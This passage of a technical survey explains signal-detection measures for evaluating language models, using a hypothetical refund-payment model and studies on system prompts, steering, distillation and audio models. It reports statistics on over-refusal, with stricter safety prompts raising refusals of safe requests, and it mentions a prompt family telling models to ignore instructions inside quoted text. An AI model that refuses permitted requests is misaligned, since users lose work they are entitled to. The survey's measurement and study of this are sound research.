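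Such scenarios have an advantage over pairs that swap "in force" for "revoked", because the word "withdrawn" can appear in a lawful case. A model that reacts only to the word would block that case. The pairs from OpenFGA and Cedar are less controlled, because their two states can differ in several facts at once. The examples are also public, so models may have seen them in training.

Choi and colleagues also had people check their cases. Two annotators and a third who settled disagreements reviewed 58 event histories, and their final judgements matched the computed answers on all 142 authorisation decisions. They rated all 42 workplace scenarios in the sample as plausible. In a separate test on 24 pairs from such scenarios, with the full history available, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 each got 19 pairs right and Mistral Small 4 got 22. On the artificial pairs, also with the full history, the models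 got only 0 to 3 of 128 right. The two tests used different tasks and instructions, so the gap can't be attributed to realism alone. Because of the gap, though, the near-zero scores shouldn't be used to estimate how often models fail with ordinary delegated permissions. Choi and colleagues limit their conclusions to a few models and fixed constructions.

Shah and colleagues used real documents and a real record of replacements, but the gaps in the record are random. In practice, records are more likely to miss particular kinds of entry, such as recent amendments. Some of the "right" answers are also disputable. All four judges flagged one decoy in which the newer document introduces a new version of a protocol, and Shah and colleagues accept that a reader might reasonably prefer to cite the newer document.

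RFCs may also make the task easier than it would be with contracts or laws. In 33 of the 48 replacements, the old and new documents had nearly identical titles, and their abstracts usually overlapped heavily. Without a status line, Gemma caught 29 of the 33 outdated citations in this group but only 2 of the 15 where the title had changed. Claude caught 30 of the 33 and 7 of the 15. The judges may therefore have treated similarity between two documents as evidence that one had replaced the other. An amendment to a contract can look nothing like the original, and Shah and colleagues leave open how well a judge would detect such an amendment, with or without a record.

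## What do prompts, steering and training change?

A developer who wants the refund model to make fewer wrong payments can rewrite its prompt, alter its internal activity while it runs, or train it further. Each of these can change its sensitivity, its threshold or both. Accuracy doesn't show which. Suppose the developer tries three changes on the shop's 200 cases:

| | Valid requests paid | Revoked requests paid | Accuracy | d′ | c |
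|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Change A | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Change B | 92% | 52% | 70% | 1.36 | −0.73 |
| Change C | 98% | 70% | 64% | 1.53 | −1.29 |

Changes A and B each raised accuracy by five points. A only raised the model's threshold for paying, while B made the model better at telling valid approvals from revoked ones. C improved that ability the most, but accuracy fell because C also lowered the threshold.

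In the equal-variance model, with as many positive as negative cases, a threshold shift can raise accuracy only to Φ(d′/2), or about 70% for the refund model. Accuracy above that limit would require better discrimination, but a smaller rise could come from either a threshold shift or better discrimination. The same is true of a rise in pair correctness. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to compare d′ and c on the same cases before and after the change, along with AUC if scores are available.

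### System prompts and refusal

A system prompt is a developer's instruction to a model that applies to every user request. Developers often use system prompts to make chatbots safer. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, examined whether these prompts help models tell unsafe requests from safe ones or only make them refuse more readily. Refusal counts as the yes answer, so refusing an unsafe request is a hit and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

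The prompts belonged to eight families, which included instructions to answer directly, refuse, ask for clarification, rely on evidence, offer safe alternatives and ignore instructions inside quoted text. Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, an explicit one listed conditions, and the most detailed one added a default for doubtful cases, such as refusing when unsure. Each level had three wordings, which made 72 prompts in total. The open models in the study received 850 requests under each prompt, while GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 because of the cost.

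Clearer prompts moved the threshold and left sensitivity about the same:

| Clarity of the prompt | Mean d′ | Mean c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a default | 2.41 | 0.36 |

Under the equal-variance model, these averages correspond to refusing about 75% of unsafe requests with vague prompts and 80% with the most detailed ones. Refusals of safe requests also rise, from 4.6% to 5.8%. A safety team that counted only refusals of unsafe requests might conclude that the more detailed prompts had made the language model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

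The prompt family also clearly affected c, which averaged 0.30 with "refuse" prompts and 0.55 with "answer" prompts, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. The clearest difference in d′ was between "answer" prompts, at 2.46, and "evidence" prompts, at 2.25, but the direction of such differences varied between models. The 0.25 gap in c moves both z(H) and z(F) by 0.25, whereas the 0.21 gap in d′ moves each of them by only about 0.1.

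Both measures varied far more between models than between prompts. A developer who needs better discrimination will probably gain more from changing the model than from rewriting the prompt.

The d′ in this study measures refusals, which aren't the same as recognition of danger. If a model answers an unsafe request by asking what the user intends, that reply counts as a miss. This could explain why d′ was also low with "clarify" prompts, at 2.28, even if the models recognised the danger equally well. The labels are also uncertain, because a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the replies, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105. For the three commercial models, the samples are so small that one refusal could change d′ by about half a unit. Gupta and Tanwisuth also had no scores to check for unequal variances, so part of the small differences in d′ may come from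 the formula, which assumes equal variances.

### Stating how common each answer is

A stated base rate is a cleaner test of the threshold than a safety instruction, because it contains no information about the individual case. Laubrock tested whether models recognise AI-written German texts, telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. He calculated d′ from the AUC of the log-odds.

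Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, which covered different models, types of text and orders of the answer options. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so c could not change. The average change in c over all 72 comparisons was 1.19.

Sensitivity (d′) changed much less, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. But the 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about four. Some of these changes in d′ could depend on the extreme thresholds. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough under every condition, the threshold (c) changed reliably in all of them and d′ in three.

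The scores suggest how a base rate can affect sensitivity. When the share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. An equal shift changes only the threshold. Before post-training, which turns a text-predicting model into an assistant, the models' log-odds shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 on average, but by nearly the same amount for every text. After post-training, the log-odds of five of the six models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the shift could differ greatly between texts. Uneven shifts can change how the texts rank by log-odds, and thus the sensitivity.

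The size of the shift also depended on the wording. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B moved by 10.65 when the sentence named the share of AI texts first and by 5.61 when it named the human share first. To move the threshold by a known amount, the shop would do better to add a constant to the log-odds than to describe its base rate in the prompt.

### Steering the threshold

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next, while the model runs. It doesn't change the prompt or the weights the model learned in training. Dong and colleagues looked for a vector that would make models more likely to act. They used the models' activations on FLIPACT, their test of everyday tool decisions, to find the direction that best predicted each model's own yes-or-no answer, whether or not it was correct.

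They then steered five models on 600 examples from When2Call, half of which required a tool call:

| Model | Share of examples with a call | c | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 60% | −0.18 → −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% → 50% | +0.10 → +0.01 | +0.5 |
| gemma-2-9b | 24% → 29% | +0.78 → +0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% → 55% | +0.39 → −0.13 | −3.2 |
| phi-4 | 57% → 59% | −0.30 → −0.33 | −3.8 |

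Steering moved all five models toward calling, but a threshold shift alone doesn't explain every model's results. Mistral's c ended closer to zero, which should have raised its accuracy if d′ had stayed the same. Phi-4's accuracy fell by almost four points although its c hardly moved. If accuracy here measures only whether the decision to call or not was correct, both models must have lost some sensitivity. The method allowed some loss because, for each model, Dong and colleagues chose the steering strength that moved c furthest toward calling while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value. This rule excluded large losses of sensitivity in advance, so the absence of such losses is weak evidence that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged.

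The vector's specificity is also uncertain. In three of the five models, it moved c at least three times as far as random vectors of the same length. In Qwen3.5-27B, it did no better than random vectors, and the small effect in phi-4 disappeared when Dong and colleagues chose the steering strength on one half of the examples and measured the effect on the other. They steered 16 models in total, of which 11 moved significantly toward acting, but only four passed both control tests.

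### Training in a new threshold or better discrimination

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. Dong and colleagues used it to make the effect of steering permanent. The teacher was a steered copy of a model, and the student was the same model without steering. They trained the student on one half of the FLIPACT questions to match the teacher's probabilities at the point where the answer begins, then tested it on the other half, which shared no situations or tools with the first.

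For comparison, they trained the same models on the right answers. The table gives the slope of the yes rate (sensitivity), the evidence score at which it crosses 50% (the threshold) and the accuracy:

| Model | Before | After distillation | After training on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / +2.33 / 60% | 0.55 / −2.11 / 64% | 1.09 / −0.02 / 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / +1.88 / 65% | 0.73 / +0.86 / 70% | 1.22 / +0.18 / 83% |
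| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 / +2.17 / 59% | 0.35 / +0.30 / 61% | 1.56 / −0.41 / 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 / +3.47 / 59% | 0.42 / +0.19 / 62% | 1.16 / +0.08 / 79% |

Both kinds of training raised accuracy in every model. Distillation moved the crossing point a long way toward acting, but no change in slope was statistically significant. Training on right answers raised the slope by more than 60% in every model and more than doubled it in two of them. It also brought the crossing point close to zero.

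A non-significant change may still be real, especially when the estimate is imprecise. Mistral's slope fell by 0.17, more than a quarter of its original value, with an error of 0.10. Dong and colleagues therefore added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a change larger than a chosen size. The test ruled out slope changes beyond ±0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b but was inconclusive for the other two models. The Qwen3-8B result is also doubtful because distillation made the model about as permissive as it had been cautious, yet its accuracy rose by four points. Its sensitivity may have improved somewhat, or the fitted curve may describe its answers poorly.

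Part of the new threshold is a preference for the word "yes". When Dong and colleagues reversed the FLIPACT questions so that "no" meant acting, most of the shift changed sign. To find out whether anything else had changed, they distilled two further students from a teacher that only favoured "yes", and compared them with the steered teacher's students on two benchmarks without yes/no answers. The steered teacher's students moved further toward acting, so distillation also changed a more general readiness to act, although for Qwen3-8B the preference for "yes" alone produced half to three quarters of the same shift.

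### When readiness to act lowers accuracy

The shift toward acting carried over to tasks that the distilled models had not been trained on. Dong and colleagues tested them on six benchmarks. Four covered decisions about acting now, such as calling a tool or asking for missing information, and two covered plans, such as whether one step must come before another. In all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they scored, c moved toward acting in each of the three training runs.

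AUC was available for five of the benchmarks, and the equivalence test ruled out AUC changes beyond ±0.02 for every model. This is better evidence of unchanged sensitivity than the slopes on FLIPACT. It also avoids the problem that made Qwen3-8B's d′ rise on one of these benchmarks while its AUC fell slightly.

The effect on accuracy depended on how readily the model acted to begin with. Accuracy here is the average of the model's accuracy on cases that call for action and its accuracy on cases that don't. It rose by up to six points in models that had been too cautious. In models that were already permissive, it mostly fell by up to four points or stayed within the margin of error. The exception was Mistral-Small-24B, which lost about ten points on When2Tool. It already acted in nearly every case that called for action, so a greater readiness to act could add little except false alarms.

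The same distilled model can therefore seem improved on one benchmark and damaged on another, even though it tells the cases apart equally well on both. Steering the five earlier models toward acting also lowered accuracy in 12 of 25 model-benchmark combinations. When Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, only one combination got worse.

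When the answer was a single token, adding a constant to that token's score worked as well as steering. This is also simpler for a team that can access its model's token scores.

Better sensitivity didn't carry over in the same way. The models trained on right answers improved greatly on new FLIPACT questions, but their d′ rose on some outside benchmarks and fell on others. These changes were no larger than those in models trained on shuffled answers.

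### Post-training can repair or reverse a judgment

Standard assistant training can greatly raise or lower sensitivity. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Before post-training, OLMo 2 had a d′ of 0.80 and Apertus had a d′ of −0.88, which means that Apertus tended to rate false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Both models answered "False" almost every time (c was 2.6 for OLMo 2 and 3.0 for Apertus, toward "False"). No single threshold would have helped Apertus, although an evaluator who looked only at the answers could have blamed the threshold.

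The first stage of post-training raised d′ to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure, for Apertus. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) could separate all the true statements from the false ones even before post-training, so the models already contained the information, and training changed whether their answers reflected it.

Post-training made models worse at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Across six model families, it lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. Here too, probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often did little better than chance or ordered the texts the wrong way round.

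Laubrock then added about 2,000 labelled judgments of news texts to a training set of 20,000 conversations for OLMo 2:

| Test texts | d′ after training with random labels | d′ after training with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| New texts of the same kind | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper articles from another source | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

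Correct labels made the model far better at judging news and textbook summaries but worse than chance on chats. The features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat messages in the same way, and some suggest that a human wrote the message.

This may also explain why, in Dong and colleagues' experiments, the threshold transferred between benchmarks but sensitivity did not. A readiness to act can apply to any question, whereas telling cases apart depends on cues that may hold for only one kind of case. If the shop trains its model on refund pairs, it should test the trained model on requests with different products and phrasing before trusting the higher d′.

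### Misplaced offsets and lost evidence in audio models

Two studies looked inside models that take speech as input to find where a judgment goes wrong. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, asked five models whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. They compared the accuracy of each model's own answers with that of two alternatives. One was a simple rule that reweighted the model's scores for the four options and added a constant to each. The other was a linear classifier trained on all the activations at the point where the answer begins. They fitted both to labelled recordings and tested them on other speakers.

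The difference between the first two levels is the decision-rule gap, which includes misplaced thresholds. The difference between the second and third measures evidence that is inside the model but missing from the option scores. Both gaps were present in all ten combinations of model and dataset, in very different proportions. These are three of the results on CREMA-D, a set of speech recordings:

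| Model | Model's answers | Best rule on the option scores | Classifier on the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Phi-4-MM | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |

Using the existing scores better would eliminate most of Qwen2-Audio's shortfall. It would help little for Phi-4-MM, which was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Peng and Nuchged also tried a correction that needs no labels. It averages the model's probability for each option over many recordings, then lowers the scores of options that the model favours overall and raises the others. With only two options, the correction subtracts

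ln(average p(yes) / average p(no))

from the log-odds of yes. If a model gave yes an average probability of 0.80, the correction would subtract 1.39. In the emotion test, this method raised the accuracy of the models' answers in all ten combinations, by 1.0 to 13.9 points, which was between 27% and 87% of the decision-rule gap.

The correction assumes that all options are equally common, as they nearly were in these datasets. The refund test meets this condition because half its cases are valid. On the shop's real requests, where 90% of approvals might be valid, the correction would treat justified approvals as bias and make the model refuse too often.

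A classifier's success also doesn't prove that the model could easily use the same evidence. Peng and Nuchged paired recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions. They copied parts of the model's activations from one recording to the other, choosing parts that carried emotional information outside the option scores. The answer changed at most 2.1 percentage points more often than when they copied random parts. The model made little use of this information, at least in the directions they tested.

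Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, studied how models decide whether a speaker describing a picture is cognitively healthy or impaired. They looked for neurons (single units in a model's layers) that were active more often for one group of speakers than for the other, then switched off the 0.5% with the largest differences for each group. In three of the five models that qualified for the test, this shifted decisions much more than switching off random neurons did. In Kimi-Audio, switching off the neurons associated with healthy speakers turned 88% of correct "healthy" verdicts into "impaired", compared with 16% for random neurons.

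A model could lose those verdicts because it can no longer tell the groups apart or because it now leans toward "impaired". The second explanation seems to fit better, since Zhao and colleagues say the neurons largely shift the direction of the decision. The models' answers also separated the groups less well than classifiers trained on the activations of the selected neurons, and changing the threshold could not fix this. The answers had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.84, while the classifiers reached 0.92 to 0.97. Classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons did about as well. Information about the diagnosis was therefore spread widely through the models, though small groups of neurons strongly influenced the verdict. The classifiers had the advantage of training on labelled recordings from the same collection, and such collections can contain shortcuts, such as differences in recording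 quality.

### Are sensitivity and the threshold independent?

In the formulas, d′ and c can vary separately, but a real intervention may change both. In experiments with people, a researcher can change the rewards for hits and false alarms while keeping the sound or image the same. In a language model, an instruction to be cautious is part of the input and passes through the same network as the case itself, so there is no general reason to expect the evidence to stay the same.

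Sampling temperature seems to be the clearest counterexample. Higher temperatures make a model choose improbable words more often. Cacioli had three small models write answers to 8,000 trivia questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. He scored each answer by the average log probability of its tokens, and treated right answers as the positive cases and wrong answers as the negative ones. Sensitivity here means how well this score separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

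As temperature rose, sensitivity (AUC) and the criterion (c) both rose in all six combinations of model and question set. For the version of Llama 3 without assistant training, AUC increased from 0.75 to 0.86 and c from −2.51 to −1.43, while the share of right answers fell from 59% to 34%. At the high temperature, the model's scores were more spread out and its right and wrong answers were easier to tell apart, although its knowledge had not changed.

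This result is weak evidence against independence in a matched-pair test, because temperature changed the answers that formed the test cases. With a decision model, the cases and the AUC stay the same at any temperature.

In another experiment, Cacioli tried to move the threshold of two of the models with a system prompt that told them to be conservative. The criterion changed by no more than 0.11, but sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and the models refused to answer 8% to 11% of the questions.

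The conclusion can also depend on which measure of sensitivity is used. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with and without assistant training and found nearly the same value for a version of d′ that allows for unequal variances (1.39 and 1.45), while c differed by 0.48. He concluded that the training had mainly changed how the model responds. But AUC was 0.77 with the training and 0.84 without it, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so by that measure the model with assistant training was also worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

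Sensitivity and threshold bias are separable enough to be useful but not strictly independent. The best evidence that they can be separated is the distillation experiment, in which c moved on every benchmark while AUC stayed within narrow limits. Laubrock's base rates moved c about eight times as much as d′ on average, but d′ changed too often for chance to explain. Unintended changes of 0.1 to 0.25 in d′ seem common when only the prompt changes. These aren't negligible beside the average loss of 0.34 that Laubrock attributes to post-training, so a developer who finds a difference of 0.15 between two models tested with different prompts can't assume that one discriminates better. Unlike the other interventions, adding a constant to the log-odds can't change AUC, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

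## What counts as chance, and what should be reported?

Guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right, but usually far fewer than half of the pairs. A model can get a pair right only if it gives different answers to the two members. If its answers are unrelated to the approval, it will get half of those differently answered pairs right on average. A guessing model that gives different answers in a share D of the pairs is therefore expected to get D/2 of all pairs right.

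The value of D depends on how the model guesses:

| Way of guessing | Pairs with different answers (D) | Expected pair correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 0 | 0 |
| Independent guesses with yes-rate q | 2q(1 − q) | q(1 − q), at most 25% |
| Always opposite answers within a pair | 100% | 50% |

If a model guesses independently on each member of a pair and says yes with probability q, it gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 0.5. The refund model says yes in 150 of 200 cases, so its q is 0.75, and independent guesses at that rate would get 18.75% of pairs right. Jiang and Zhai use the same reasoning to calculate how often guesses would agree, which is q² + (1 − q)². For the refund model this is 62.5%. The guesses would differ on the remaining 37.5% of pairs and be right on half of those, which again gives 18.75%.

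An irrelevant detail can make a model's two guesses in a pair always opposite. Suppose the evaluator numbers the 200 cases so that the two versions of each request have consecutive numbers, in random order, and includes the numbers in the prompt. A model that pays whenever the number is even gives one yes and one no in every pair. It gets about half the pairs right without using the approval.

### A test that always found a signal

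In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) nearly assumed, mistakenly, that chance is always 25%. The study looked for traces of rejected options inside a language model. Gemma 4 31B chose between two routes through a small network, and Sion trained a probe to read from the model's activations how the other route would have continued. The networks came in pairs with the same best choice, but the two possible continuations of the rejected route swapped roles between them, which reversed the probe's correct answer.

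Sion originally planned to compare the share of pairs in which the probe was right both times with 25%. Before collecting the data, Sion tried this test on simulated probes whose answers carried no information about which answer was right. When a simulated probe always gave opposite answers within a pair, it got both answers right in about half the pairs, and the test indicated a signal in 100% of the simulated datasets.

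The replacement test compares accuracy on single networks with 50%, which is chance level regardless of how the guesses within a pair are related. To get a p-value, it averages the results within each family of related networks and subtracts 50%. If the probe is only guessing, each family's result is as likely to be above zero as below it. The test therefore flips the signs of the family results at random many times and counts how often the overall average is at least as high as the real one. In 5,000 simulated datasets of each kind, the false-positive rate was 2.46% with independent guesses and 2.24% with opposite guesses, close to the intended 2.5%. On the real data, the probe was right 52.1% of the time (p = 0.18), so Sion found no clear signal.

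Sion tested a probe rather than the model's own answers, but the same test works for refund pairs. Since accuracy equals (1 + R − X)/2, the test compares R with X. Suppose the refund model gets 36 pairs right and reverses 6, as expected if its answers were independent at its hit and false-alarm rates. If it were guessing, each of these 42 pairs would be equally likely to be right or reversed, and the probability of getting 36 or more right would be less than one in 500,000. A model with 36 correct and 36 reversed pairs would also score above 25%, but it would show no sign of following the approval.

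A very simple method may be enough to beat chance. In an earlier experiment with six possible answers per network, Sion calculated a chance level of 1/36, or 2.8%, for getting both networks in a pair right. A simple classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5% of the pairs right, while the probe got 2.0%. A probe that scored 10% would have beaten chance easily but done worse than this classifier. In the refund test, a program that searches for the word "revoked" might get every pair right, so the evaluator should report such a program's score next to the model's.

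### Does a low joint score add anything to low accuracy?

A model that makes many errors will get few pairs right even if its errors are scattered at random. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, introduced "relative consistency" to account for this. It compares a model's pair correctness with that of hypothetical models with the same number of right answers, placed at random.

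With a right answers over n pairs, the number of fully correct pairs can be anything from a − n (or zero, if that is negative) to a/2, rounded down. If every placement of the right answers is equally likely, the probability of exactly r correct pairs is

P(r) = C(n, r) × C(n − r, a − 2r) × 2^(a − 2r) / C(2n, a),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. The first factor chooses the fully correct pairs, the second chooses the pairs with one right answer, and the power of 2 chooses which member of each of those is right. Relative consistency is the probability of getting r correct pairs or fewer.

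In one of Johnson and Marasović's examples, a model gets 130 of 200 cases right, the same number as the refund model, and 45 of 100 pairs right. Its relative consistency is 93.0%. Another model gets 150 cases and 55 pairs right, but its relative consistency is only 37.1%. Johnson and Marasović would still prefer the second model in practice. They recommend relative consistency for studying what makes a model consistent, for example when comparing training methods.

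They also applied relative consistency to results that Gardner and colleagues had published for contrast sets. A model that analysed sentence structure had an accuracy of 55.3% but got only 17.3% of its pairs right. Its right answers were spread over many half-correct pairs, and its relative consistency was close to zero. A reading model got a similar share of its pairs right, 17.6%, with an accuracy of only 40.1%, and its relative consistency was 97.8%.

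For yes/no decisions, however, a lean toward one answer can lower the measure and look like inconsistency. The refund model's 36 correct pairs give it a relative consistency of about 0.5%, because placing its 130 right answers at random would produce 42 correct pairs on average. But random placement would make the model right about equally often on positive and negative members, whereas the refund model is right on 90% of the positive members and 40% of the negative ones. At those rates, independent answers would give 36 correct pairs on average. Even 40 correct pairs, the most these rates allow, would give a relative consistency of only 24%.

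Differences in difficulty can instead raise relative consistency, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge by listing equal difficulty among their assumptions. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 90% on half of the requests and 40% on the rest, regardless of approval status. Its overall accuracy is again 65%. If its errors are otherwise independent, it gets about 48 pairs right, and the mixture of easy and hard requests alone gives it a relative consistency above 99%.

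A better comparison for the refund model holds the hit rate and the false-alarm rate fixed. The evaluator leaves the 100 answers to the positive members in place, shuffles the 100 answers to the negative members among the requests and counts the correct pairs again. Over many shuffles, the count averages 36 and falls between 33 and 39 about 99% of the time. A model with 36 correct pairs therefore does as well as chance predicts at these rates. If it had only 30, its answers within a pair would be more alike than chance predicts, which is the effect large case offsets would have.

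### Crossing rules with cases

In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) used this kind of shuffling to interpret a stricter test than matched pairs. They gave models an arithmetic rule and one or more records, each containing three whole numbers, x, y and z. In the yes/no task, the model decided whether the rule's result was above zero. In the other tasks, it rated a record or chose the record with the lowest or highest result.

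Each group of four questions, or quartet, crosses two rules with two states (a state is the record or set of records in the question). This is one of their yes/no quartets:

| Record (x, y, z) | Rule 1: xy + max(y, z) | Rule 2: xy − (y − z) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −8, 0) | 0, so no | 8, so yes |
| (0, 6, −10) | 6, so yes | −16, so no |

Every row and every column is a matched pair. A model that ignores the record gets at most one question right in each column, and a model that ignores the rule gets at most one right in each row, so neither can get all four right. For the shop, a similar quartet could cross the approval status with two policies, one allowing payment only while an approval is in force and the other only after it has been revoked. A model that merely reacts to the word "revoked" would fail this quartet.

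Lai and colleagues report both the share of single questions answered correctly and the share of quartets with all four answers right, averaged over the tasks:

| Model | Single questions right (%) | Full quartets right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choices | 32.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B before extra training | 33.8 | 0.5 |
| The same model after training on other rules | 53.1 | 13.2 |
| Jev | 55.3 | 22.1 |

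Jev got more than half of the questions right, but it got all four answers right in fewer than a quarter of the quartets. To test whether its individual errors explained this gap, Lai and colleagues shuffled its answers between quartets, exchanging them only between questions with the same task, number of options, right answer and position in the quartet. This kept Jev's accuracy on each kind of question the same but removed any link between the four answers in a quartet. Over 1,000 shuffles, an average of 21.3% of quartets were fully correct, with a 95% range of 19.8% to 22.9%. Jev's actual score of 22.1% is within this range, so it is about what its individual errors would produce.

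Raising Jev's overall accuracy to the fourth power gives too low a chance level for quartets, because its accuracy varied widely between tasks. It answered 91% of the yes/no questions correctly but only 39% to 50% of those in the other three tasks. The fourth power of its overall accuracy of 55.3% is 9.4%, which would make the 22.1% of quartets it got right look surprisingly good. On the yes/no task alone, it got 66.7% of quartets right, close to the 66.5% from shuffling and the 67% from raising its accuracy on that task to the fourth power.

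In the task of choosing the record with the highest result, Jev got 13.2% of quartets right, above the shuffled range of 6.3% to 11.8%. This may not mean that it judged those quartets as wholes. When Lai and colleagues exchanged answers only between quartets with the same two rules, the shuffled average moved closer to the real score, which suggests that some pairs of rules were easier than others. Narrower groups also leave less to exchange. Even in the original shuffle, 80 of the 240 groups in this task contained only one answer.

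Matching the shuffled score also doesn't make the model reliable, because an application that needs all four answers to be right would still fail in 78% of quartets. The results come from artificial arithmetic rules, so they are a poor guide to how often Jev would misread a refund policy.

In a separate test with permission rules, Lai and colleagues show that ordinary accuracy can be misleading. Always answering "deny" was right on 78.1% of the questions about rules with exceptions, because most requests in that sample should be denied, and it solved no quartets. Qwen3.5-9B was right on only 76.3% of the questions but solved 2.5% of the quartets.

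### How certain is 36 out of 100?

A different set of 100 requests would probably have given a different number of correct pairs. The Wilson interval is a good way to express this uncertainty for a share. With an observed share p in n independent pairs, the 95% interval is

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n).

For p = 0.36 and n = 100, the centre is 0.365 and the half-width is 0.092, so the interval runs from 27% to 46%. The shop can be fairly sure that the model gets fewer than half of such pairs right, but it can't tell whether the true share is 30% or 42%. Halving the width would take about 400 pairs.

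The n in this calculation is 100, even though the model gave 200 answers, because each pair yields one result. For measures that combine both answers, the simplest method is to resample whole pairs. Resampling single answers can give intervals that are too wide or too narrow. The standard error of H − F is

√((R + X − (R − X)²) / n).

For the refund model, H − F is 0.30. Its standard error is 5.7 percentage points with 6 reversed pairs, but would be 4.6 with none and 6.4 with 10. Treating the 200 answers as independent gives a standard error of 5.7 points in all three cases.

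Results from different pairs can also be correlated. If the evaluator tests five wordings of each request, the test has 500 pairs but only 100 requests. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, gives the usual correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of results per request and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 500 pairs contain about as much information as 167 independent ones. The standard error of R is then 3.7 points, instead of the 2.1 calculated by assuming that all the pairs are independent. If the five results were always identical, that assumption would make the standard error too small by a factor of √5, which matches the rule of thumb in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

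This mistake seems to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. As with d′, the remedy is to resample all versions, wordings and runs of a request together. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for any group of related results. If the evaluator wrote the 100 requests from 15 templates, all the results from each template would have to be resampled together. Even this correction is unreliable with so few groups. *GYROval* cites a recommended minimum of about 50 groups and states that with 11 to 20, a test intended to give 5% false alarms may give 8% to 12%.

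Unlike adding requests, running the same prompt several times measures how much the model's answer varies while the case stays the same. Lai and colleagues sent Jev 320 questions in three equivalent wordings, twice each. Answers to identical requests differed in about 9% of comparisons, and answers to different wordings in about 35%. To calculate uncertainty, they kept all six answers to a question together and resampled whole quartets. Studies that run each prompt once can't measure how much answers to identical requests differ. *AuDiR* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, used one response per question and acknowledges that it didn't measure how stable the responses were. It also warns that its Wilson intervals ignore the dependence between related questions.

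### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose a second model gets 46 of the same 100 pairs right, 10 more than the refund model. Comparing two separate shares of 36% and 46% gives a p-value of about 0.15. But both models answered the same requests, so the evaluator should look at the pairs that only one of them got right. This is McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models on pairs of sentences. If b pairs are right only for one model and b′ only for the other, the test statistic is

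χ² = (|b − b′| − 1)² / (b + b′).

If the new model alone is right in 11 pairs and the old one alone in 1, the statistic is 6.75 and p is about 0.009. If the numbers are 25 and 15, the statistic is 2.03 and p is about 0.15. The difference is 10 pairs in both cases, but in the second the models disagree so often that a difference of 10 could easily be luck.

For scores such as the within-pair shift, the equivalent method is to subtract one model's result from the other's for each pair. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the standard error comes from the variance of these differences. It is smaller than the unpaired standard error if the same requests tend to be difficult for both models.

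When only a few pairs separate the models, an exact binomial calculation is better than the χ² formula. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared an audio model with human judges in 48 small groups of at most eight clips. Intervals that ignored the pairing flagged seven differences, but only two passed an exact McNemar test. In some of the others, all five clips on which the judges disagreed favoured the same judge, which would happen by chance one time in 16 (p = 0.0625). Such a result is weak evidence of a difference, and it doesn't show that the judges are equally good.

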